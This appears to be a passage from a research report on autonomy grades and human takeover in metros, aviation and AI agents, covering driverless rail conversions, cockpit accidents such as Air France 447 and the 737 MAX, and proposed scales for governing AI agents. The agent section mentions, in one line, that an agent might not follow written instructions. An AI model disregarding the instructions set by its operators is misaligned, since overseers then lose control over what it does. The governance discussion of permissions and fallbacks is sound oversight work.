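| End of 2023 | 2,279 km | About 116 | 60 |

The newest row comes from UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), which puts driverless lines at 11% of the world's metro length and 14% of its 831 lines. In 2016 UITP forecast 2,200 kilometres of driverless lines by 2025, as Sadler (2016) reported in *Automated metros experience surge in global growth*. By UITP's own count, cities reached that length two years early. UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* (2020) forecast that the length would triple between 2018 and 2023, but it only slightly more than doubled.

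These lengths are less exact than they look. Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030* cites a study by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger that found only 1,686 kilometres in 2023. By that count, the total was still some way short of the 2016 forecast. The study expects more than 3,400 kilometres by 2030. Since 2023, Riyadh has opened six driverless lines totalling 176 kilometres, and the Chinese city of Jinan opened three lines on a single day in December 2025, according to Wikipedia's *List of driverless train systems*.

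The growth of driverless metros shows that cities like driverless operation for new lines. It is weaker evidence about replacing drivers on old lines, because conversions made up less than 7% of the growth that UITP forecast after 2018.

### Paris line 1, before and after

Line 1 of the Paris Métro opened in 1900 and carries about 750,000 passengers a day. Its operator, RATP, converted it to GoA4 without any long closure. According to Île-de-France Mobilités (2012), the region's transport authority, heavy construction lasted from September 2007 to April 2011, and the first driverless trains carried passengers in November 2011. They shared the line with trains that had drivers for about the next 13 months.

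During the shared period, drivers sometimes had to walk on tracks that driverless trains were using, so controllers had instructions to cut the power whenever they were in doubt, Île-de-France Mobilités explained at the time.

RATP replaced all the signalling, bought new trains and installed platform doors. It later converted line 4 in much the same way, between 2016 and December 2023. The table combines figures for the two lines from RATP's rail expert Brodeo (2016), in *Automation in urban public transportation*; the Community of Metros; RATP Dev's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*; and Groupe RATP's *Vous faciliter la ville avec le métro automatique* (2026).

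| Measure | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1, shortest interval between trains | 85 seconds | Same as line 14, driverless since it opened in 1998 |
| Line 1, capacity | 30% higher | Before conversion |
| Line 1, average speed | 4% higher | Forecast, not a measurement |
| Line 1, trains needed for the same interval | 6% fewer | Forecast, not a measurement |
| Line 1, time to recover the investment | Within 15 years | Operator's estimate |
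| Line 4, peak service delivered | 102% of plan | 91% before conversion |
| Line 4, regularity | 98% | 79% before conversion |
| Line 4, energy use | 15% lower | Before conversion |

The regularity figure probably refers to line 4, since Groupe RATP gives it next to its description of that line but does not specify which line it covers. Delivering 102% of the plan means running more trains than scheduled.

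These are large improvements, and the before-and-after comparison is much more informative than a driverless line's results alone. Dubai's metro, for example, was 99.7% punctual in 2024, according to ITU's *Dubai’s self-driving transport strategy*, but Dubai has no similar line with drivers for comparison. The weakness of the Paris figures is that they come from the operator, which advises other cities on automation and runs driverless metros abroad.

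UITP lists Nuremberg's 2009 conversion as a success, alongside that of Paris line 1. Nuremberg left its platforms open and relied on detectors that stop trains when somebody is on the track. Comparing its accidents before and after the conversion would therefore show the effect of removing the driver more clearly than the same comparison for line 1, which added platform doors when it converted.

### Cost, staff and energy

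RATP Dev cites UITP estimates that fully automated metros cost 15–30% less to run than conventional ones, use up to 15% less energy and need 5–10% fewer trains. The savings come from staffing, energy and better availability. Driverless lines are usually newer, so part of the difference would probably exist even if they had drivers.

The International Railway Journal reported that UITP thought converting a line to driverless operation could pay for itself within a decade if the city did it when the old trains and signalling needed replacing anyway. Such a city should count only the additional cost of going driverless, because it has to replace its signalling in any case. Brodeo's figure for line 1 is longer, at 15 years.

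Brodeo lists lower staffing as a direct saving on line 1 but also expects the new equipment to need extra maintenance. A fair count of staff would include controllers, station staff and the people who walk to a stranded train, as well as the drivers who left. Operators also gain some protection from staff shortages. French metros have been recruiting many new drivers, and the French state's annual safety review of metros, *Rapport annuel 2024* (Fasquel, 2025), suggests that their inexperience partly explains a rise in trains passing stop signals.

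### What arrives together with the grade

By the end of 2018, 72% of driverless metro length used radio-based signalling (CBTC), and 77% of stations on driverless lines had platform doors, according to UITP. Among lines and stations opened in the previous decade, both shares were 87%. Comparing GoA4 lines with all other lines therefore largely means comparing modern equipment with older equipment.

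Although he is presenting the case for automation, Brodeo credits only the social and economic gains to GoA4 specifically. He attributes better safety and performance to GoA2 and every grade above it. Experience on the RER A, a busy suburban line across Paris, fits this view. Automatic driving on its central section, with a driver still in the cab, cut two minutes from the journey between Vincennes and La Défense, according to Groupe RATP.

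RATP replaced the trains and control system on Paris line 14 while extending it, but the grade stayed the same because the line had been driverless from the start. RATP Dev reports that the line nearly doubled in length while using almost the same amount of energy to move its trains. A higher grade cannot explain that saving, so new equipment may also account for some of the 15% saving on line 4.

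The French safety figures point the same way:

- Operators recorded 4,280 deliberate intrusions onto tracks without platform doors in 2024, and 79 onto tracks with them. Lines without doors carry more passengers, but not 54 times as many.
- On rubber-tyred metros, passengers fall over inside the train more often when a driver is at the controls. But among driverless metros, the VAL, a small French type, has far fewer falls than larger trains. So the type of train matters even when the grade is the same.
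- New automatic controls on some rubber-tyred lines caused extra emergency braking in 2024 while engineers fixed early faults, which increased the risk of falls. A conversion can therefore make one kind of injury more likely for a while.

Fasquel warns that French lines differ too much in trains, platforms and equipment for a safety ranking of networks to be meaningful. The same objection applies to a simple ranking by grade.

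### When driverless lines fail

The following failures, six on driverless lines and one on a line with drivers, involve quite different functions.

| Event | What failed | Who was responsible for it |
|---|---|---|
| Yokohama, 2019: a train left a terminus backwards and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people | Driving. A wire that told the motors which way to turn had broken | System |
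| Kuala Lumpur, 2021: an empty train hit a driverless train head-on, injuring more than 200 people | Keeping trains apart. An employee was driving the empty train by hand, in the wrong direction | Normally the system, but staff during manual driving |
| Shanghai line 15, 2022: a passenger died after a platform door trapped her as she got off | Preventing injuries between platform and train | System, though a station employee had come to help |
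| Rennes line b, 2023–2024: two incidents closed the line for five weeks and then for more than five months | The guidance system, in the second incident | Outside the twelve functions in the rail grades |
| Toulouse, February 2024: a train missed a station, a passenger pulled an evacuation handle, and more than 1,000 people had to leave eight trains | Stopping at the platform, then managing the disruption | System, then system and control-centre staff |
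| Lille line 1, December 2024: eight trains had to be evacuated between stations | A computer | System |
| Paris line 11, October 2024: a train with a driver moved off with a passenger's clothes caught in its doors | Checking that it was safe to start | Driver, who had skipped the check |

The Yokohama accident is the strongest argument for keeping a driver. Under GoA4, the system was fully responsible for moving the train, and a single broken wire sent it the wrong way. A driver might have noticed at once and braked, but would have had only seconds before the train hit the buffers.

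The Kuala Lumpur line's grade did not describe how all of its trains were running. The line was at GoA4, but one train was temporarily under manual control, without the protection that normally keeps trains apart.

The French cases from 2023 and 2024, which Fasquel describes, caused no recorded injuries but a great deal of disruption. Averages can hide this kind of failure, because a line could be very punctual whenever it is open and still be closed for five months, as in Rennes.

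Drivers cannot prevent every accident either. Between September and December 2024, three people died after falling onto the tracks in front of trains on Paris metro lines 2 and 11. In at least two of these cases the driver braked immediately. Neither line had platform doors, which would probably have prevented all three deaths whether or not the trains had drivers.

Accidents that seriously injure several people at once are too rare on French metros to show whether higher grades are safer. Fasquel reports none at any grade since the state began tracking them in 2006.

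### The case for keeping the driver

Drivers have long objected that a controller can see where a train is but not what is wrong with it, and won't be the one who goes to fix it. RATP Dev partly agrees, acknowledging that with no staff on board, an incident can escalate faster if passengers feel that nobody is looking after them. In Toulouse, one passenger stranded eight trains by pulling a handle.

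French operators organised more evacuations on lines with drivers than on driverless lines in 2024, so driverless trains do not seem to strand people more often. But the evacuation rate for all lines has tended to rise since 2015. Driverless lines also still need staff who can drive, and these staff have had to take over by hand more often since 2020. Fasquel attributes this to ageing systems and to early faults in new ones.

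Unions also object to the loss of drivers' jobs, and the savings that operators advertise come partly from cutting those jobs. RATP Dev recommends showing staff their future roles, such as supervision, maintenance or helping passengers, before a project starts. That may protect current employees, but the operator may still employ fewer people in future.

Some of the cities with the most experience of driverless metros have kept drivers on most of their lines. At the end of 2024, ten of Paris's 16 metro lines were at GoA2 and three at GoA1. RATP plans to bring lines 3bis, 7bis and 10 up to GoA2 but no higher. Two of these are very short branches, where more frequent trains would be less useful than on line 1. In Marseille, both lines that UITP had listed for conversion were still at GoA2, though the project was under way.

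Even RATP Dev advises going driverless only where a line has a real operational need or needs more capacity. Eric Peissel, an engineering executive at WSP whom it interviewed, suggests GoA3 as a way to avoid paying for platform doors on an existing line. But RATP Dev generally prefers moving directly to GoA4, because engineers may have to redesign an intermediate system later.

Staying at GoA2 also has risks. Brodeo warns that drivers struggle to keep the skills they need for rare breakdowns, and that confusion over whether the driver or the automatic system is responsible could be disastrous. A sceptic of GoA4 therefore has to show that a driver who mostly supervises is safer than no driver, which is harder than showing that driverless trains sometimes fail.

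### A comparison that would settle it

The ideal test would change only whether the trains have drivers. An operator would install the signalling, trains and platform doors, run the line at GoA2 for a year or two, and then move it to GoA4. A similar line would get the same equipment but keep its drivers, to show how much of any change came from ridership, the economy or staff getting used to the equipment.

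Shanghai line 10 comes close. According to Wikipedia's list, it opened in 2010 at GoA2 and GoA3 and moved to GoA4 in 2020, so its signalling and trains may have stayed largely the same. But world metro ridership fell by 40% that year because of the pandemic. Emptier trains spend less time at platforms and run more punctually, so researchers would have to exclude at least two years on either side of the change.

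Paris will soon have a better opportunity to separate the effect of removing drivers from the effect of new trains. Groupe RATP expects new trains on line 13 in 2027 and driverless operation by 2035. If drivers stay for several years after the trains arrive, RATP could measure the effect of the trains separately. Line 12 is due to get the same type of train and renewed automatic controls, so it could serve as the comparison if it keeps its drivers. Unless RATP finishes installing platform doors on line 13 well before removing the drivers, the effects of those two changes would be hard to distinguish.

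Two lines would be enough to compare intervals, delays, energy and total staffing, and probably injuries too. France recorded 582 people injured or killed on 2.6 billion metro and RER journeys in 2024, excluding suicides. At that rate, a line as busy as line 1 would have about 60 casualties a year, so a drop of a third should become clear within a few years.

Only four of those 582 people died, about one every two and a half years on a line that busy. If going driverless halved the risk of death, detecting the change on a single line would take decades. To detect it sooner, operators would have to pool records from many conversions, including the dates on which each line received its signalling, trains and doors. The Community of Metros' *Metro Automation* study already gathers operators' experience of conversions through questionnaires and a workshop in Madrid in March 2025, so a network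 for collecting such records exists.

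## Whether people can take control back: evidence from cockpits

SAE International's Level 3 depends on a driver who responds to a request for help. Under the MASS Code, crews should always be prepared to take over, and autopilots are certified on the assumption that pilots react to a fault within seconds. Aviation has the best evidence on whether people can do this, because an airliner's recorders time the actions of the machine and the crew to the second. Investigators mostly study flights that ended badly, so their reports are better evidence of how takeovers fail than of how often they fail.

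### Air France 447: the first minute

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. Without consistent speed readings, the autopilot disconnected. The captain had just gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The times below come from the final report by the BEA, France's accident investigator.

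| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One co-pilot takes the controls and soon raises the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speed readings |
| 31 seconds | The speed display on the left is correct again |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning begins; the pilot adds full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
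| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recordings end as the aircraft hits the Atlantic |

All 228 people on board died. The engines and control surfaces worked throughout, and the ice disrupted each speed display for about a minute at most. If the pilots had held a suitable nose angle and thrust, they could have waited for the readings to return. Instead, they took the aircraft outside its safe flight limits in less than a minute. BEA concluded that the pilots probably never understood that they had lost only their speed readings.

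The pilots got poor information from the cockpit. No message showed that the speed sensors disagreed. The stall warning also stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then rejected the readings that triggered it. When the pilot lowered the nose, which is how a pilot recovers from a stall, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

The two co-pilots had 9,483 flying hours between them, but neither had trained to fly by hand or handle unreliable speed readings at high altitude. They had spent thousands of hours with the autopilot engaged, which gave them little practice for flying when it disconnected.

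Regulators had classified a loss of airspeed readings as "major", two classes below catastrophic, because they expected pilots to diagnose it quickly and follow the right procedure. BEA objected that this relies on pilots both controlling the aircraft and diagnosing the problem, two abilities that can fail together. A pilot who is struggling to steady the aircraft can't also work out what is wrong, and one who doesn't know what is wrong may steer badly.

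### Asiana 214: a takeover that nobody noticed

Unlike the Air France crew, who knew that they were flying the aircraft, the pilots of Asiana flight 214 didn't realise that they had become responsible for its speed. On 6 July 2013 their Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco when it began climbing to 3,000 feet, an altitude set earlier in case they abandoned the landing. To stop the climb, the pilot disconnected the autopilot and reduced the engines to idle. The Los Angeles Times (2014), citing investigators, reported that this put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to maintain a set speed, into a "hold" mode in which it no longer did so.

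The aircraft struck a seawall just short of the runway. Three of its 291 passengers died, according to NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board. The final moments went as follows:

- At about 500 feet, the aircraft sank through the correct approach path with its engines still at idle. Nobody made the standard callouts for that height.
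- A low-speed alarm sounded. Four seconds later, the pilot who was monitoring the approach tried to add power.
- At 46 feet, the control column began to shake, a warning of an approaching stall.
- At 29 feet, the monitoring pilot called for them to abandon the landing. The aircraft hit the wall 2.5 seconds later, according to *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013*.

A four-second response is about as fast as certification guidelines expect, but it was still too late. Whether a person can take over in time depends as much on when the warning comes as on how quickly they react.

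The NTSB blamed the crew for mismanaging the descent, unintentionally switching off the automatic speed control and failing to watch the speed. It also found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described the complicated autothrottle inadequately, which made such a mistake more likely. For example, the autothrottle would have resumed controlling the speed if both flight directors, the displays that guide manual flying, had been off at the same time, but the NTSB found no mention of this in the 777's manuals.

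An autonomy grade would have helped little here, because anyone grading the flight by which systems were switched on would have concluded, as the pilots did, that the machine was controlling speed.

### The 737 MAX: four seconds in a safety assessment

An assumption about pilots had influenced the design of the two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed. A program called MCAS tilted the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too steeply into the airflow. MCAS operated only while the pilots were flying by hand, so the aircraft was at a low grade of autonomy on most scales at the time. The program moved part of the tail for up to about ten seconds. If the pilots corrected the movement and the sensor reading stayed high, it moved the tail again five seconds later.

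Boeing had to classify what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. The assessment depended on the pilots as follows:

1. Pilots would recognise the problem within one second and react within three more, as ThePrint describes the assumption.
2. They would therefore stop the movement before it became dangerous, so Boeing classified the failure as "major".
3. That class did not require the more rigorous analysis that might have exposed the flaws in the design, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), which summarises Indonesia's final report.
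4. MCAS went into service relying on one sensor at a time, which the rules allow for a major failure but not for a catastrophic one.

Under the FAA's current limits, a catastrophic failure must be 10,000 times rarer than a major one. Assuming that pilots would respond within a few seconds could therefore save a great deal of engineering work.

Boeing tested pilots in a simulator but simulated only the movement of the tail. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alarms at once would affect pilots. Boeing told the investigators that it used the same assumptions for all its models and that they followed FAA guidance.

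| Who | Response to MCAS |
|---|---|
| Pilots as federal guidelines imagined them | Four seconds |
| Boeing test pilot in a simulator, 2012 | More than ten seconds |
| Lion Air crew on the day before the first crash | Three minutes 40 seconds to stop it; they landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | Corrected it more than 20 times but never switched it off; 189 people died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | Switched it off after two activations, then apparently switched it on again; 157 people died |

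The test pilot called the situation "catastrophic", according to the US House Transportation Committee's investigation of the aircraft (2020). CBS News reported that Boeing noted the result in six internal reports over several years but never told the FAA or the airlines. Most pilots didn't know that MCAS existed.

The crew that landed safely showed that a takeover was possible, though they took 55 times as long as the guidelines assumed. The Ethiopian crew's experience is in some ways more worrying, because they responded correctly but too late for it to be enough. Four months earlier, the FAA had instructed pilots to switch off the electric trim and leave it off, and this crew did switch it off. But by then the tail was so far out of position that they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, they seem to have turned the electric trim back on, and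 MCAS activated again.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the rules. The House Transportation Committee staff report *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) treats that as evidence that the rules were flawed, because an aircraft model that met them had crashed twice in less than five months.

### One pilot awake: the EASA study

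European rules allow a pilot to nap during flight for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes of recovery. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed longer periods during the cruise in which one pilot would fly alone while the other slept. EASA commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as keeping two pilots on duty. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) examined solo periods of 150 minutes, including the time needed to wake the second pilot and hand over.

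The researchers first described how two pilots handle events such as fires, engine failures and medical emergencies, then worked out what would change if one pilot were asleep. They drew on published research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

One experiment in an Airbus A320 simulator examined fatigue and boredom. It had few participants, so its results are only suggestive. While one pilot flew alone and the other rested, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Crews handled an engine fire equally well with and without an interrupted rest. But the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began, so the experiment didn't test the hardest case, a fire that starts while one pilot is still resting.

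In the other experiment, in an A350 simulator, a pilot who was alone during a medical emergency chose the wrong diversion airport. The crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. Most participants also struggled to follow the rule that a newly woken pilot should stay out of decisions for a fixed time, especially if that pilot was the captain.

The study identified several problems for which it found no adequate solution:

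| Problem | Why it remains |
|---|---|
| The pilot on duty becomes ill or drowsy | In a 1971 simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation, and up to four minutes. No available device detects as wide a range of signs |
| Nobody checks the pilot's decisions | Software can check some predictable tasks, but people are poor at catching their own errors |
| The second pilot wakes up groggy | Impaired thinking can last up to 35 minutes |
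| The cabin suddenly loses pressure | At 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot might have only 15 seconds to wake up, understand and put on a mask |
| The pilot needs the toilet | Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between breaks on average, which is less than the solo period |

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". If the applicant has to prove safety, that is enough to withhold permission, even though it doesn't establish that solo cruising is dangerous.

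A companion study, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), covered flights with only one pilot from take-off to landing. It cites American records from the 1980s. On scheduled airline flights, pilots became incapacitated 51 times, and each time the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely. On charter and similar flights there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, and all the deaths were on single-pilot flights. People can therefore take over reliably from another person who has been doing the same job beside them. The second pilot already knows where the aircraft is and what it is doing, whereas the Asiana crew did not know what their autothrottle was doing.

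Complete medical incapacitation is rare, at about 0.45 cases per 10 million flight hours. Milder forms seem far more common. Pilots in the project's survey reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 hours. The survey did not define "subtle incapacitation", so the researchers assume this figure includes impairment from excessive fatigue.

To protect passengers if the only pilot collapsed, the aircraft would need to be able to choose an airport, fly there and land by itself. The pilot would then mostly monitor the automation but still have to make difficult decisions at unpredictable moments. Automation that makes it acceptable to fly with one pilot would therefore also make it harder for that pilot to take over.

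### The manufacturers' case

The project consulted Airbus, Dassault and Embraer (Ferraiuolo, 2025, *Final report on stakeholder engagement*). Manufacturers argue that modern cockpits already automate most of the cruise, and that new equipment, procedures and training could make up for the absent pilot. In 2022 Airbus set out design aims that included detecting drowsiness, reducing workload, helping with system failures and making the aircraft more resilient. Some aircraft can already descend automatically after losing cabin pressure or steer away from a collision. Airlines could operate long flights with fewer pilots, and each pilot would have more chances to sleep.

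The accidents give this argument some support. Every one of these aircraft had at least two pilots in the cockpit when it crashed, so having a second pilot does not always prevent a crash. Air France 447 might have survived, whoever was on board, if the aircraft had kept itself flying steadily after losing its speed readings.

But the manufacturers gave the researchers no details of how their systems would work, so the researchers could not judge them. EASA's conclusion also took the current cockpit as its reference, so a better one might still pass. In June 2025 EASA said it needed more research and new technology before it could recommend single-pilot flights. It foresees a "smart cockpit" that monitors pilots' alertness and lightens their work, but wants evidence from ordinary two-pilot flights first, according to Gilbert's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*. Starting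 with two-pilot flights makes sense because the second pilot can act as a safeguard while engineers find out what the new equipment misses.

### Autoland: the machine as the fallback

Garmin's Emergency Autoland takes over from the pilot, which reverses the usual arrangement. Garmin developed it after a 1999 crash in which a business jet flew on for nearly four hours with unresponsive pilots. A passenger can start it with a button, and it starts by itself if the cabin loses pressure or the pilot does nothing for a long time. It chooses an airport, flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

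Garmin's Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Autoland engaged and landed the aircraft safely near Denver. It repeatedly broadcast "pilot incapacitation", although both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks. They had chosen to leave it on because of icing, cloud, mountains and the unexplained loss of pressure, according to the operator's statement in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation*.

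The false message, much like Boeing's four seconds, came from an assumption about people. Low cabin pressure suggests that pilots may be unconscious, but it doesn't show whether they have put on their masks. The broadcast also misled people on the ground. ABC News first reported that the pilot was incapacitated and later corrected its story, according to a note in *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (Sweeney and Ali, 2025).

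According to The Air Current, Garmin and the FAA had based the system's approval on the assumption that the pilots were incapacitated. This let Garmin meet a lower standard of reliability than the one for automatic landing systems on airliners. If, for illustration, such a system crashed on one flight in 100, it would still save lives when no pilot could fly. But if two healthy pilots would crash only once in 10,000 flights, leaving the system in control would make their flight 100 times more dangerous. The King Air's pilots faced much worse conditions than usual, so their choice to leave the system in control may well have been reasonable.

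The pilots were also poorly equipped to supervise Autoland. They could not change radio frequency without cancelling it. The flight manual did not mention that the system can't abandon a landing and try again, and it is unclear whether any operator had formally trained pilots to work with it. The operator said the pilots were ready to resume control, but if a vehicle had blocked the runway, they would have had to realise that only they could make the aircraft climb away. The FAA opened an investigation, and Garmin said it would learn from the event. More than 1,700 aircraft have the system, so other pilots may face the same choice.

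### What makes a takeover credible

A scheme that relies on a person taking over should specify how much time they will have. That time has to cover noticing the problem, understanding it, acting, and the vehicle's response. A designer could allow a few seconds for a familiar fault with one obvious remedy, but should allow minutes if several alarms sound together and more than half an hour if the person may be asleep. The MASS Code specifies "ample time" but sets no minimum, so each applicant and government would need to agree on a figure. If the vehicle can't provide that much time, it needs a safe fallback that works without a person.

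The person also needs to know which functions the machine has stopped performing and what to do first. After the MAX crashes, the NTSB recommended that the FAA develop standards for systems that direct pilots to the most urgent action when many alarms sound. On a ship, a remote operator would need to see that the software has stopped avoiding collisions before reading a list of failed sensors.

Practice should match the conditions in which takeovers happen. For example, an airline could switch off a simulator's autopilot at high altitude, without warning, and remove the speed readings at the same time. Total flying hours are a poor substitute for this practice, as the Air France co-pilots showed.

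To settle how far regulators can rely on pilots, researchers would need to test ordinary airline pilots with all the alarms a real fault produces, and report the slowest responses as well as the average. Even large simulator studies would have limits. If a potentially fatal fault occurs once in 100,000 hours, pilots must mishandle it no more than once in 10,000 times to meet the limit for catastrophic failures. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 tests without a pilot mishandling the fault.

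Records of ordinary flights could supply much more data. Before the Air France crash, other crews had repeatedly failed to use the procedure for lost speed readings, but BEA found that the industry's reporting systems had not revealed this. Airlines could pool recordings of every unexpected autopilot disconnection, including the many that end safely, and measure how long the crews took to recover.

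Resolving the dispute over smaller crews requires another measurement. On two-pilot flights, airlines could record each time one pilot corrects the other's mistake or notices that the other is unwell, while a monitoring system logs the problems it detects without alerting the crew. Comparing the two records would show how many of the problems caught by pilots the system missed, and how many it caught that the second pilot did not.

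## Whether these schemes fit AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. For example, an agent that handles complaints for a shop might look up an order, issue a refund and email the customer. The term has no agreed definition, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator. But an agent usually consists of a model, its instructions, a memory, tools, and controls on how it may use them.

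Researchers and companies have proposed many ways to grade agents since 2025, and they disagree in much the same way as the older industries.

### One scale for the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades an agent's autonomy by what its user does, and illustrates the levels with a request for a research report.

| Level | User's role | How the report gets written |
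|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises articles |
| L2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent divide the work, and the user can take over any part |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and writes, and asks the user for advice |
| L4 | Approver | The agent asks only for passwords, approvals or help when it is stuck |
| L5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can only read its logs or switch it off |

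These levels, like the driving levels, depend on the designers' choices. A very capable agent is still at L1 if its designers let it act only on the user's command.

Other proposals borrow from older scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five roles and traces such scales to undersea robots. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) draws on scales for surgical robots and cars to define three levels of medical agent, and finds that no current system fully reaches the third. A proposal published by the Cloud Security Alliance uses the driving levels as a model because regulators, insurers and consumers all understand them.

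The terms can be confusing because different scales may apply the same word to different parties. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng and colleagues' scale, which grades the user's role, with one by Morris and colleagues, which grades the AI's. "Consultant" describes the user at Level 3 of Feng's scale and the AI at Level 2 of Morris's.

Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an independent body states the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it after changing any of them. Approval of an automatic landing system similarly depends on the runway.

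An evaluator would find an agent's level by giving it tasks to attempt alone, then repeating them with more and more help until the agent reached a required success rate. This test fits badly with the definition of the levels, because an agent with a better model could be assigned a higher level even if the designers had not changed the user's role.

The levels also don't measure risk. As Feng and colleagues point out, an agent that can earn money after one simple approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

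### Several scores instead of one

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) scores agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions, much as ALFUS used three axes for robots. One dimension, efficacy, combines how much an agent can change its environment with how much that environment matters to people. Another, generality, is the range of tasks the agent can do.

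| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy score, although AlphaGo could only move stones on a board and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could operate a computer. Their efficacy scores reflect this difference.

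IMDA's two dimensions are the range of actions an agent's tools allow and how freely the agent decides what to do. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar division, with five levels on each dimension. Under this scheme, a company can control an agent by restricting the systems it can reach or by reserving decisions for people.

Other papers divide up the work. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of authority: to perform a task, to break it into parts, to start it, and to change how people and AI work together. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building a language model, the developers rated AI's autonomy in each part of their own work. They chose Level 4 for running experiments and for deployment, Level 2 for designing the model and its learning algorithm, and Level 3 for the other seven tasks. They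 concluded that no single level described the whole, and JARUS rates drone functions separately for the same reason.

### Permission based on risk

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the oil company ExxonMobil use one scale for what an agent can do (C1 to C5) and another for what the company allows it to do (A1 to A5). The agent's capability sets the upper limit on permission. Reviewers choose a lower level if the risk requires it, and if even A1 is too risky, the developers must redesign the agent. This resembles how EASA links a scale to the severity of failure.

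Much depends on whether people can undo an action. Zheng and colleagues contrast an agent that saves code to a version-control system, where engineers can restore the previous version, with one that sends commands to a chemical plant.

The software company Dayos went further and dropped the scale of capability. According to IMDA, the company considered how bad a mistake would be for each type of request to its IT department, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

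| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets | Resolve them with the user, subject to later audits |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, new software on live systems | Nothing |

Official bodies have mostly avoided a single grade. IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement, adapted from Feng and colleagues, but treats autonomy as one of many risk factors. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) reports that NIST, the US standards institute, is working on agent standards, open protocols, and security and identity. In May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) issued guidance with five other agencies from the United States and its allies. According to TechInformed, they advise organisations to start with low-risk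 tasks and not to give agents unrestricted access.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends that companies list an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects, instead of classifying its design. This is the closest proposal to the IMO's list of ship functions.

### What agents could borrow from industry

Operating limits transfer well to AI agents. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes writing an operational design domain (ODD) for general AI systems, as engineers do for driverless cars, and compares this with the approval of a particular aircraft design. Many of the limits are easier to enforce for software, since an IT department can block an agent's access to the internet but a shipowner cannot keep fog away from a camera. IMDA recommends such blocks over written instructions, which an agent might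 not follow.

An ODD for an agent can also include rules about what the agent is permitted to do. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that can navigate a crowded hospital corridor but is not allowed to enter it at certain hours. If the robot leaves its ODD, its controller would put it in a safe state, restrict its plan or hand control to a person.

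Even a simple fallback helps. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) reports that agents behaved much more safely, with little loss of usefulness, when told in their instructions that they could quit.

Aviation's approach to evidence is also useful for assessing AI agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) presents 12 measures of reliability that draw on aircraft, nuclear plants and cars. Tests of 15 models showed that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

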